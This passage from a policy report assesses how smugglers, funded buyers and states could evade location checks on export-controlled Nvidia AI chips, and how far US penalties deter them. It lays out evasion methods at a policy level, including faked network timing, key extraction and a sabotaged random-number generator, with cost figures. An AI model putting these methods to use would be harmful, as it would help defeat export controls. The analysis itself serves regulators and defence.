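| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | January | Two seven-month rentals of servers with eight H200s each | 441,700 and 441,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | 4 September | Two H200s | 796,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | 21 October | Two H200s | 874,700 |
| A university institute | April | Computing services that required at least 24 A100s | 375,000 |
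| National Supercomputing Center Jinan | 17 June | "One batch" of RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers | 148,500 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June for the H100; A100 date not given | A server with one H100; four A100s | 355,000 and 344,000 |
| Shenzhen University | September | Three H100s | 769,800 |

These universities bought 12 chips, excluding the Jinan batch, and rented at least 56, including servers with eight A100s and eight A800s that Northwestern Polytechnical used. Together that is about 2% of the cluster that DePue's study estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Shenzhen and Wuhan purchases show that universities in general want these chips, but are not in themselves evidence of military use.

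The October purchase cost 437,350 yuan per chip, or $61,500 to $65,600 depending on the exchange rate. That is about twice the H100 price used earlier, although the October price may include other equipment. For the same money, the university could have rented an H200 for about four and a half years at the January rate. When a university rents, the company that owns the server also handles any location check.

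A military laboratory may have work that needs only a few chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, says one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading open-weight Chinese model for cyber operations or the development of autonomous weapons. Nvidia says it would be "silly" to think that China's military would rely on a few dozen second-hand GPUs. Nvidia is right about training the largest models, but may not be about smaller jobs like these.

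Public tenders also give only a minimum estimate of orders. A secret programme would presumably not advertise its orders, and both of Northwestern Polytechnical's H200 notices were no longer accessible by 12 November.

It is unclear where the university's supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, got the chips. If somebody smuggled them into China, a location check might have caught them. But a dealer could also have resold some of the H200s that the US government licensed for China. The licences don't cover blacklisted users, so the resale would still be diversion. The chips would pass a check that only determined whether they were in China, because they were allowed to be there. To notice that a military university had them, a regulator would need a record of who owns each chip, or an inspection.

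### Who bought Earthmade's servers

The Earthmade case could point to much larger state purchases, but public accounts differ on who the customer was. According to the Los Angeles Times, the indictment alleges that Lui sold servers to the Chinese government. In the Justice Department's announcement, that claim comes from Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI's counterintelligence division, who refers to "hundreds of millions of dollars' worth" of technology. In a statement, the lead prosecutor says only that the servers went to China. Kovar describes the recipient of the 27 best-documented servers as a China-based buyer.

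None of these statements names a ministry, military unit or laboratory, so "the Chinese government" could mean any of them, or perhaps a state-owned company. If the allegation is true, the scheme involved an estimated 8,500 chips, 125 times as many as the university contracts above. An assessor should record the state's role as alleged until a contract or delivery address supports the claim.

### What a state can add

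A state's clearest technical advantage is a failure-analysis laboratory, where chipmakers find out why a chip broke. According to Ansari, staff in one could strip away the package to expose the silicon, touch microscopic needles to individual wires to read signals, and use a focused ion beam to cut or reconnect circuits. They could use these techniques to look for an attestation key or to disable the circuits that protect it. Ansari also cites a RAND study of hardware controls, which found that the security features on existing chips such as the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for cloud customers who share a machine.

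Northwestern Polytechnical's four H200s would be enough to start such work. The size of a purchase is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a possible attack, because a laboratory can study a handful of chips, while a large training run needs thousands. A management school that buys two H200s may be a public buyer, but its purchase belongs with state programmes only if there is evidence that national laboratories or intelligence staff are involved.

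A state also has influence over companies on its territory. It could tell a data-centre operator to turn inspectors away, or have a telecoms company blame a network fault when 500 chips stop responding to location checks. A private diverter would have to bribe or deceive those companies.

Intelligence services can also look for help inside foreign firms. Radio Free Asia reports that a former Megaspeed executive is suspected of collecting intelligence for Beijing and helping Chinese clients get restricted chips. The suspicion is unproven, and nothing published so far connects it with attestation keys. There is firmer evidence that technology from Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, reached a state-linked institution. Gerut reports that Cadence admitted in a plea agreement that employees had transferred sensitive design technology to a Chinese university, which US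 authorities believe builds supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions. The case involved design tools, not the secrets of any AI chip, but people who can design chips are better placed to take one apart.

A state can also spend longer developing an attack than a trader with $10 million of stock, who can't wait two years for one that works. It can study each generation of chips as it comes out and keep the results until it needs them. Its staff face little risk of prosecution at home for this work, though they might have to avoid travelling to countries that would arrest them.

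### When the tools are already paid for

RAND's caution about tools that states already own also applies to laboratories. A leading intelligence service may have bought the equipment and trained the specialists years ago for other targets, and would then pay only for the extra work.

In a hypothetical example, the laboratory costs $100 million and the attack takes 20 people one year, at $100,000 each. A company starting from nothing would spend $102 million. If each chip brought in $9,500, as assumed earlier, the company would need 10,737 chips to break even. A state that already has the laboratory would spend $2 million and need 211 chips.

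State laboratories have limited time, however, and specialists who spend a year attacking Nvidia's keys can't spend it on a foreign army's radios. A state's priorities are therefore a better guide than its budget to whether it will attack location checks. If its military can rent enough chips from a domestic supplier, defeating a location check may be a low priority.

Prior investment also reduces only the one-off cost. Already having a laboratory does not make each chip cheaper to open, so Ansari's argument about scale applies here.

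### From one chip to thousands

Ansari accepts that states can break individual chips but argues that they couldn't break thousands. In the earlier smart-card example, breaking 10,000 chips would take about 120 technicians a year. The number of machines is also a limit. If each chip needs three working days on a machine, ten machines could process about 833 chips a year. They could finish 50 chips for a weapons laboratory in three weeks, but a shipment the size of Earthmade's would take more than ten years.

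Ansari's phrase "economically implausible" probably overstates that limit. With 102 machines, a state could process 8,500 chips in one year. At $2 million each, the higher equipment price used earlier, the machines would cost $204 million, or $4,800 per chip if the state kept them busy for five years. A large state could afford that. It would have more trouble finding so many machines and skilled operators, and it would have to hide a small factory.

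The argument also depends on every chip needing its own physical attack. Laboratory staff who read the firmware out of one chip might find a programming mistake that lets software extract the key from every chip of that model. The laboratory work would then be needed only once, and the attack could be copied like any other program. Nvidia might be able to fix the mistake with an update, but the diverter would not want to install it.

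A compromise during design or manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious danger, would not require anyone to open or work on individual chips. Suppose, for example, that each new chip picks its own private key at random, and a saboteur weakens the random number generator so that it can produce only about a trillion different keys (2⁴⁰). Almost every chip would still have a unique key, and all of them would appear to work normally. Somebody who knew about the flaw could generate all the candidate keys and compare them with the public keys in the chips' certificates. At a million candidates per second, one machine could find the private key of every chip in the production run in less than two weeks.

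China would find a supply-chain compromise hard to arrange. Ansari notes that as of 2023 the advanced chip factories belonged mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Chinese intelligence would therefore need an insider or a network intrusion at a foreign firm, well before the chips went on sale. It might also prefer to keep such access for spying. A hidden flaw in Nvidia's keys could help it spy on data centres around the world, and using the flaw to cover for smuggled chips would risk revealing the flaw. Ansari is right that a supply-chain compromise would do more damage than a laboratory attack, but it may well be less likely.

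Inspectors could look for the tamper evidence that Ansari wants by examining chips, cutting samples open or checking a registry for inconsistencies. This would work better against laboratory attacks than against a supply-chain compromise. A needle or an ion beam may leave marks, whereas a chip with a weakened random-number circuit would look the same as every other chip in its batch. Inspectors would also need access to the chips, which they are unlikely to get inside a Chinese military site.

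### Buyer, helper or tolerant government

Press reports often say that "China" obtained some chips, but this can describe very different levels of state involvement.

| Role of the state | What it contributes | Public evidence | How to grade the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys chips for its own use | Money and orders | Small university and military contracts; Earthmade's alleged sales | By the resources behind the purchase |
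| Helps a private buyer | Laboratory work, intelligence or pressure on suppliers | None proven | State programme for skill, funded buyer for volume |
| Tolerates smuggling | Little risk of punishment at home | Published tenders, lawful repair shops | In the diverter's own tier, with a smaller loss if caught |

Of these roles, helping a private buyer would be the most dangerous for a location check. An AI company with 3,000 diverted chips has enough of them to spread the cost of an attack, but it may lack a suitable laboratory. If a state gave it the $2 million attack from the example above, the cost would be $667 per chip. No public case shows a state helping a chip buyer in this way.

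State tolerance is much better documented. Tom's Hardware reports that buying and using the restricted chips wasn't illegal in China after the American ban. Universities listed the chips in public notices, and according to Baptista, public buyers must verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, so Chinese officials have had many chances to notice this trade. Tolerance makes diversion safer but doesn't give a trader any new technical skill.

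### China's objections and its own limits on Nvidia

China has objected to chip tracking as a security risk. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

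In a statement to Gerut, the spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington criticised export controls more broadly, accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and harming global supply chains. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist location-based locks, because the locks give chip-producing countries power over other people's infrastructure. This objection is weaker against a check that only reports where a chip is, but a government that expects such checks to lead to locks has a reason to oppose both.

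Beijing could go further and order Chinese operators to disable tracking software. Engineers who tampered with chips would then be obeying the law, and state laboratories could help them openly. But a chip with its tracking disabled would stop responding to location checks. A regulator with a registry of chips would notice the missing responses, which are easier to detect than forged ones.

China itself has also restricted purchases of Nvidia chips. When Bloomberg reviewed the university tenders, the authorities were still blocking Chinese AI companies from buying H200s, partly to protect the domestic chip industry. They had also steered companies away from the H20, according to Thubron. Nvidia has since sold some H200s to China.

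These limits could mean that the state doesn't much need American chips. Nvidia says China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official now at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bloomberg that military-linked institutions ask for Nvidia chips because they are better and there aren't enough Huawei alternatives. The prices in the Northwestern Polytechnical contracts support his account, at least for research laboratories. The limits also reduce the lawful supply, which may push some buyers towards smugglers. But a government that holds back legal imports seems less likely to use its best attackers to defeat location checks on smuggled chips, unless its military and its industrial planners want different things.

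### No known attack by a state

There is no public case of a state defeating an AI chip's identity check. As with the organised networks, this is very weak evidence that states cannot do it, because there was no compulsory check to defeat.

A successful attack might not become public. A copied key produces a valid signature, so the regulator would see a normal reply from the permitted country. We would expect to see no known cases if no state had tried, but also if a state had a working attack it hadn't used. A regulator shouldn't lower its estimate of a state's ability because no cases are known, or treat their absence as a sign of hidden success.

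The public record shows that state-linked buyers have obtained chips without such an attack. Northwestern Polytechnical had been on the Entity List for 25 years when it got its H200s from a local dealer.

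## What each group can do against location checks

If location checks become compulsory, a diverter could respond in five ways: leave the check unanswered, falsify the records behind it, manipulate the timing of replies, extract a chip's key, or compromise the chips' design or supply before they go on sale. Anyone could leave a check unanswered, and most diverters could falsify a document. Extracting a key takes rare skills, and corrupting a chip design takes access that perhaps only a state could get.

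### Not answering

The simplest evasion is to keep the chip off the internet. This costs nothing to develop and almost nothing per chip, and a courier with six chips can do it as well as an intelligence service can. The chips stay useful because a training cluster needs fast links between its own machines but can run without an outside connection.

Stronger hardware doesn't solve this problem, because even a chip with a perfectly protected key can't reply when its cable is unplugged. A manufacturer could build chips that slow down or stop unless they receive a fresh digital licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses such designs, and Ansari describes one that cuts a chip to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. But this would turn a location check into a remote lock, and chips without the lock would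 keep running.

A much easier answer is a rule that sets a deadline for replying to a location check and a consequence for not replying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to nuclear non-proliferation, where refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. The rule can also make refusal itself a violation, so nobody has to prove where the chip went. The reporting duty for exporters in the committee's text of the Chip Security Act is a partial version of such a rule.

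The rule needs to allow for chips that miss location checks for legitimate reasons. Some break or sit in warehouses, and O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading AI developers want to disconnect their clusters from the internet to protect their models. Owners could declare disconnected sites in advance and accept inspections instead. For broken chips, the regulator could set a threshold. If a fleet of 2,000 chips loses about nine a year, as estimated earlier, and failures are independent, 20 or more would fail in only about one year in a thousand. A regulator could reasonably ask about 20 chips that stopped responding, and an honest owner could show it the broken ones.

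When a chip stops answering location checks, investigators still have its serial number, its last known location and the date of its last reply. If 300 chips in Malaysia all stop answering in the same week, investigators know which freight records to read. But the rule doesn't recover the chips, and it has little effect on a front company that has already closed.

How a chip owner responds to location checks depends more on whether it minds being caught than on its technical ability. IAPS distinguishes "covertly adversarial" owners, who will spend heavily on an attack but want to hide it, from "openly adversarial" ones, who don't mind discovery. A company that wants to keep buying chips is in the covert group, so it has a reason to pay for false replies. A military laboratory in China is better equipped for such an attack but may not mind discovery, in which case it would probably just unplug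 the chip.

### False records

A false record costs roughly the same whether it covers eight chips or 800, so the total cost depends mostly on the number of companies or orders. Most diverters already know how to falsify records. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks alone are useful only against people of low to moderate sophistication. The evidence a false record leaves is usually a contradiction, such as a customs record that doesn't match the registry.

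Serial numbers are also weak evidence, because people can forge them on chips and racks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them as a first screen and then verifying a chip's identity cryptographically while it is powered on.

False records are more dangerous when they support another evasion. According to IAPS, an owner can reliably use network delays to fake a chip's position only if the chip is within several hundred kilometres of its registered location. A diverter using this method for chips in China would want them registered just outside the border. A regulator should therefore be suspicious if a small firm in northern Vietnam suddenly registers 5,000 chips.

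The best countermeasure is a random physical check, such as the embassy return requests described earlier. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, a missing or late chip would trigger an investigation, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. If an owner has diverted 200 chips from a fleet of 2,000, 30 random requests have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one missing chip. If only ten chips are gone, the chance falls to about 14%. Random requests therefore work well against bulk diversion but would often miss someone who takes a few chips from each site.

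### Manipulated timing

An owner can easily slow a chip's replies, which makes the chip's location less certain. AI Frontiers notes that a very broad result could itself be a warning sign. Ordinary network delays could also produce one. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond, a delay that long can't rule out any place on Earth.

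Slow replies can mislead schemes that estimate a position from several delays. Gill and colleagues (2010), cited by IAPS, moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. The regulator can counter this with a hard time limit. If a reply comes too late to rule out a restricted country, the regulator treats the chip as unconfirmed, as it would a silent one. O'Gara and colleagues call this assuming the worst. The limit works only with enough nearby landmarks, because otherwise honest owners will fail the check too often.

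Faster replies are more worrying because they can make a chip look closer than it is. A private cable can speed up replies by avoiding the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that leasing one between Kaliningrad and Gdansk, about 100 km apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Spread over 3,000 chips, that is $2.60 to $39 per chip, but a seller with eight would pay at least $975 per chip. Large fleets benefit most because the cost depends mainly on the length of the route.

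A private cable helps only where the regulator has loosened the time limit to allow for ordinary internet delays, because the cable can't carry a signal faster than light travels in glass. For example, a landmark in Hanoi that accepts replies within 3 milliseconds would pass a chip 200 km away in China if a direct cable returned its signals in 2 milliseconds. A stricter limit would fail that chip, but it would also fail many honest owners in Vietnam.

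Radio links can be faster than fibre because signals travel through air at about 300,000 km per second. A regulator can account for this by using the speed of light in a vacuum in the formula, which gives a limit that no attacker can beat. A 10-millisecond reply to a Singapore landmark then means the chip is within 1,500 km rather than 1,000 km, which still excludes Hainan. Based on its own trials with real delay data, IAPS warns that honest chips might fail this stricter test in more than half of cases. The cautious formula therefore works much better far from a restricted border than near one.

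An attacker could also break into the landmarks and alter their measurements. This is mainly a one-off effort, although the attacker has to keep control afterwards. In research that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the landmarks shifted a position by about 700 km. Altered measurements may disagree with those from neighbouring landmarks, and O'Gara and colleagues describe a method that still gives a usable answer when some landmarks are compromised. A regulator should also avoid relying on landmarks inside China, where the state could physically access them.

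### Extraction of a chip's key

A copied key defeats the check and leaves no sign in the replies. James Petrie, who designed the off-switch described earlier, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the silicon itself and that removing it would take highly specialised tools.

O'Gara and colleagues report that scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that methods for inferring secrets from a chip's power use or emissions keep improving. Even so, a physical attack may leave marks on the chip or destroy it, and if every chip has its own key, the attacker must repeat the work for each one.

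A software attack can be much worse than a physical one because it works on every chip with the same flaw. In an invented example, a physical attack costs $1 million to develop and $8,000 per chip, including breakage, while a software attack costs $5 million to develop and nothing more for each chip.

| Chips | Physical attack, cost per chip | Software attack, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $133,000 | $625,000 |
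| 300 | $11,333 | $16,667 |
| 3,000 | $8,333 | $1,667 |
| 10,000 | $8,100 | $500 |

The software attack costs more for small numbers of chips, but its developer can sell copies. If 500 small sellers with eight chips each shared the cost, they would pay $1,250 per chip. Nobody would need a laboratory, and the work could take minutes per chip instead of days. But a widely sold tool is easier to discover, because investigators could buy a copy.

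If the regulator discovers that a laboratory has extracted one chip's key, it can stop trusting that key. But if a software flaw exposes the keys of a whole model, the regulator can't trust a reply from any chip of that model, including those that belong to honest owners.

The manufacturer may be able to fix the flaw, but a diverter will try to keep the old firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the H100 appears to have protection against reverting to older versions, but says it is probably not secure enough. Some firmware is in permanent memory that no update can change. A flaw there may require replacing the chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. A location scheme should therefore require recent firmware as well as a valid signature, and the manufacturer should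 pay outside experts to look for flaws before the chips ship.

Random return requests also work against copied keys, because a key copied to another machine doesn't help the owner deliver the original chip to an embassy in Kuala Lumpur the next day.

### What experts say about existing chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on 18 expert interviews and concludes that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. This RAND working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of chips, but it is still the best published account of what hardware-security specialists think.

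Hardware protections have a mixed record. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got past those of leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and device identity. However, people now rarely get past the start-up protection of an iPhone with current software, although they often did a decade ago.

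Academics also said chipmakers seldom invite leading outside laboratories to test their hardware by attacking it. When the paper was written, Nvidia had no programme to pay people who report flaws. Companies that do pay rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw, which is far less than the $30 million that the AI company in the earlier example could justify spending. One expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security.

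This makes the boundary between the lower tiers and the funded buyer less reliable. The graduate student had almost no budget, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a group can't carry out an attack just because it is poor. But one person's success against an Intel module doesn't show that the same person could break Nvidia's keys.

Better protection exists for smaller devices. O'Gara and colleagues describe memory that erases its contents when tampered with, and enclosures with a fine electrical mesh that detects drilling. Engineers have mostly tested these on low-power products such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs heavy cooling. False alarms are another problem. If each server's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 1,000 servers would have about two a week.

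### Hardware fingerprints

The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would make stolen keys less useful. An attacker who reads out a stored key can copy it exactly, but the physical behaviour of a chip's silicon should be much harder to copy.

The prototype's accuracy of up to 100% is promising, but perfect scores in small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, if the prototype made 100 identifications without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, each round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce 3,000 errors.

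The fingerprint also has to identify the same chip after four years, even as the chip ages and its temperature and software change. Bitdefender's *Researchers Discover How to Use GPU Based Fingerprinting for User Tracking* describes an older study of 2,550 devices, in which adding a GPU fingerprint to an existing tracking method extended the average time websites could track a visitor from 17.5 to 28 days. A chip registry would need to do much better, and it might, because a data-centre tool has far more access to the hardware than a browser does, and because website visitors can become unrecognisable for reasons unrelated to the GPU.

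Recognition accuracy also doesn't measure how hard fingerprints are to fake. An owner who controls the server might try to imitate the expected response in software. Until independent teams have tried this on many chips, fingerprints look better as a second check alongside keys than as a replacement for them.

### Compromise of design or supply

A saboteur does nearly all of the work once for a whole production run, as in the example of the weakened random number generator. The work mostly requires access and patience.

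This kind of sabotage is hard to find in modern chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that smaller features and more layers help hide a saboteur's changes from a defender, just as they help hide security circuits from an attacker.

Inspectors can take finished chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the approved design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the chip industry already has methods for this, and that inspectors could save time by examining different layers on several copies at once. If a saboteur changed the whole production run, even a small sample would contain the change. The comparison won't reveal sabotage in the approved design itself, so independent experts need to review that too.

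### The tiers compared

The ratings in the matrix apply if the scheme has a chip registry, a separate key in each chip and a time limit that allows for ordinary internet delays, and if nobody sells a ready-made attack. "Costly" means the attack might work but could easily cost more than it brings in. In a cell marked "sourced", the main reason comes from a named work, but matching that work's categories to these tiers still takes some judgement.

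| Evasion | Small seller | Organised network | Funded buyer | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not answering | Within reach: needs only an unplugged cable (judged) | Within reach: a front company can close before questions arrive (judged) | Within reach: but silence draws attention to a company that wants to keep buying (judged) | Within reach: can order operators to refuse checks (judged) |
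| False records | Costly: the story often fails when someone checks the buyer (judged, from court cases) | Within reach: front companies and false papers are its usual methods (sourced: court cases, some still untested) | Within reach: can leave the paperwork to middlemen (judged) | Within reach: can create false companies with genuine papers (judged) |
| Manipulated timing | Out of reach: too few chips to pay for a private line (judged) | Costly: needs network specialists and chips registered near a border (judged) | Within reach near a border: can afford a private line (sourced: IAPS) | Within reach near a border: may already have such lines (sourced: IAPS) |
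| Key extraction | Out of reach: no laboratory or specialists (judged) | Costly: would have to hire outsiders and trust them (judged) | Costly: commercial tools exist, but physical attacks suit selected targets (sourced: Ansari) | Within reach for a few chips, costly for thousands (sourced: Ansari) |
| Design or supply compromise | Out of reach: no access to designers or factories (judged) | Out of reach: its known contacts are in sales and logistics (judged) | Costly: would need an insider at a foreign chip firm (judged) | Costly: realistic for a state, but slow and a risk to its spying (sourced for ability: Ansari; judged for cost) |

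The least certain grade is probably the one for key extraction by a funded buyer. If the buyer's engineers found a software flaw that worked on every chip of a given model, the grade for that model would change from "costly" to "within reach" until the manufacturer fixed the flaw. Help from one insider could also change several grades, so an assessor who knows of an insider should regrade the whole column.

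### What AI hacking skills change

AI already makes some false records easier to produce. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could replace a live video tour with synthetic footage of a data centre that appears to comply. They recommend unscripted requests during the tour and fixed cameras that film each other. AI could also help inspectors, since language models can compare thousands of invoices and shipping records.

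AI might put software attacks on chips within reach of people with few skills. O'Gara and colleagues called language models' offensive cyber abilities "nascent" in 2025, but the strongest systems of 2026 are well past that stage. If such a system did most of an expert team's work, it would reduce the one-off cost of developing an attack. If AI cut that cost in the earlier break-even example from $1 million to $50,000, break-even without legal loss would fall from 105 chips to six, fewer than one server holds. With an expected legal loss of $2 million, break-even would still be 216 chips, so fear of punishment would matter much more than the cost of the attack.

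These figures are invented. The small seller would still need access to a capable model that would help, and chips to test on, because a failed attempt might disable one. An organised network has more spare chips and could hire someone to supervise the work, so it may gain the most from AI. A funded buyer already has engineers and a state already has specialists, so AI would mainly save them time.

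Government tests offer some evidence about these skills. Ansari notes that the UK AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models before release by agreement with their developers. A model's success in a test against software or a simulated network is a good reason to expect cheaper software attacks. It doesn't show that the model could find a flaw in Nvidia's firmware, which may be much harder to examine than the test targets.

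Such tests show even less about attacks on hardware, because breaking into a simulated company network doesn't involve opening a chip's package, placing a needle on a wire or keeping the chip working afterwards. AI can help interpret measurements once somebody has taken them, and O'Gara and colleagues report that machine-learning methods have already defeated some established protections against attacks that use such measurements. The diverter would still need the equipment and a trained operator.

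A regulator should therefore set separate requirements for software and physical attacks. It would be sensible to assume that any tier might soon obtain a software attack, and to require signed firmware, fast repairs and outside testing from the start. The physical requirements can still depend on which tier the scheme has to stop.

Defenders can use the same AI systems, and the manufacturer has the advantage of access to its own source code and design files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that AI could make it cheaper to prove mathematically that a small piece of security software works as intended. That would help most with new chips, because a flaw in the permanent memory of chips already sold could not be fixed, however quickly an AI system found it.

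## How far penalties deter each group

If 216 chips in Malaysia stop responding to location checks, the landmark servers record the date, but only a government or a supplier can penalize anyone for it. A diverter who expects no consequences can ignore the checks, however well the chips protect their keys. US law allows very heavy penalties for diversion, but courts have imposed few of them so far, and many of the people involved live where US agents can't arrest them.

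### What the law allows

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls sets the main penalties. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The section also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors can charge brokers who never delivered a chip.

BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the violation was wilful, but it must offer the accused a hearing. The maximum is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* page and the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, give the dollar figure, which started at $300,000 and normally rises with inflation every January. OMB, the White House budget office, cancelled the 2026 increase (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*), and the law firm Baker McKenzie confirms that this applies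 to export-control penalties.

The fixed sum matters only for small deals. For six chips worth $120,000, twice the value is $240,000, so the maximum penalty is the fixed $374,474. For a $7.6 million order, the maximum is twice the value, or $15.2 million.

| Sanction | Limit | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | 20 years per wilful violation | People whom US agents can arrest or have extradited |
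| Criminal fine | $1 million per wilful violation | Convicted people and companies that have assets |
| Civil penalty | $374,474 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | Anyone subject to US export rules, though BIS may struggle to collect abroad |
| Forfeiture | The goods, the gross proceeds and any property used in the crime | Convicted diverters with property within a US court's reach |
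| Denial of export privileges | Up to 10 years after a conviction; temporary orders of up to 180 days, renewable | Firms that need American goods |
| Entity List | No fixed end date | Foreign companies and institutions that need American goods |
| Loss of supply | The seller decides | Customers who buy openly from Nvidia or its partners |
| Fall in share price or credit | None | Listed companies and heavy borrowers |

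The statute covers more people than prosecutors have charged. It applies to anyone who buys, finances, uses or services an item knowing it was exported illegally. A Chinese AI company that runs chips it knows were smuggled may be breaking American law, and so may a Shenzhen repair shop that knowingly fixes them, although neither breaks Chinese law.

Denial orders could be the most useful sanction against front companies. A temporary order needs no prior hearing, and it bars other businesses from taking part in export deals with the person or company it names. After a conviction, BIS can extend the ban to people and firms connected with the offender through ownership, control or a responsible position. That makes it harder for the offender to start again under a new company name, but only if BIS can show the connection.

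### What courts have done so far

The only prison sentence clearly on record in these cases is one year and one day. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California gave it to a Chinese national in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips. The defendant was probably one of the two in the ALX Solutions case, since the court and the offence match. If so, the sentence was about 5% of the 20-year maximum that the Justice Department cited at the arrest.

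| Case | Defendant | Position at the start of December 2026 | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably ALX Solutions | One Chinese national | Sentenced to one year and one day | 20 years on the original charge |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hsu | Pleaded guilty in October 2025; sentence unclear | 15 years |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Gong and Yuan | Pleaded not guilty | 10 or 20 years, depending on the charge |
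| Janford Realtor | Ho, Li, Chen and Raymond | No outcome known | 20 years per export violation |
| Super Micro | Sun | Pleaded guilty; sentencing due in September 2027 | 30 years on the March 2026 charges |
| Super Micro | Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; released on bond | 30 years |
| Super Micro | Chang | Fugitive | 30 years |
| Three brokers | English, Kelly and Zheng | Zheng in custody in May; later position unclear | 20 years per export violation |
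| Earthmade Computer | Lui | Awaiting trial | More than 20 years |
| Singapore server case | Five people | Awaiting trial | 10 years per money-laundering charge, for Shi |

Hsu's 15 years consist of ten for smuggling and five for the export violation, according to Covering Katy News. It also reports that he agreed to cooperate and could get a lighter sentence. His sentencing was due on 18 February 2026. The 30 years for the Super Micro defendants is the sum of the maximum sentences on three counts, 20 years for the export conspiracy and five for each of the other two, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

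Liaw's trial may not start until March 2027. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says the court postponed it from November after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Tom's Hardware still gave the trial date as 2 November after Sun's plea in October. Patel isn't a strong source, so the new date is unconfirmed, but the article does give a reason for the change.

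Adding up the maximum sentence for each count makes prison terms look much longer than they are likely to be. In an older case, Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer who helped send military-grade chips to China, faced up to 219 years after a jury convicted him on 18 counts, according to The Next Web's *Engineer nabbed smuggling US military-grade chips to China faces 219 years* (2019). The Justice Department later announced that the judge had sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $300,000. His associate Kiet Mai, who had posed as a customer, pleaded guilty to one count of smuggling and got 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to a second Justice Department announcement.

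The chip cases might still produce long sentences, because the values are high and most of the main defendants haven't been sentenced. Some defendants were also jailed well before any verdict. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Ho and Chen were in a county jail after their indictment. Prosecutors asked for Lui to be detained because of a "serious risk" that he would flee, according to NDTV Profit.

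There is less evidence about forfeiture. In the Janford case, prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s that agents stopped, but no court is known to have ordered it yet. Confiscation may also cost the seller little if a customer has already paid for the chips, as when Fortune Global paid the deposit on Hsu's second order.

### What companies have lost

BIS has been much harsher on large companies with money to collect. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, for $126 million of illegal shipments to China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows. Gerut puts BIS's penalties and forfeitures for semiconductor technology sent to China at nearly $420 million over the 12 months to May 2026, so the Applied Materials penalty was about 60% of the total. Cadence, the chip-design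 company, accounted for much of the rest, and neither company had diverted AI chips.

Hao Global, Hsu's company, could in theory face a proportionate fine too. FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* gives the maximum as twice the gross gain from the offence. But *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the US attorney in the case said the company had "virtually no assets or resources". A court could therefore collect little of a large fine.

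Super Micro is not a defendant, but the case has hurt the company. Its shares fell in March 2026, and ServerNews reports that shareholders sued that month to recover their losses. In April, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, sent it a subpoena. *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that another shareholder sued the directors and officers in October, accusing them of enabling the alleged scheme and harming the company.

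Whether the company lost customers is less clear. Super Micro says the indictment had no impact on its business operations. Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose 123%, although analysts had hoped for more. But that was the fiscal third quarter, which ended in March, so most of those sales came before the charges and wouldn't reflect the loss of any customers who left in April.

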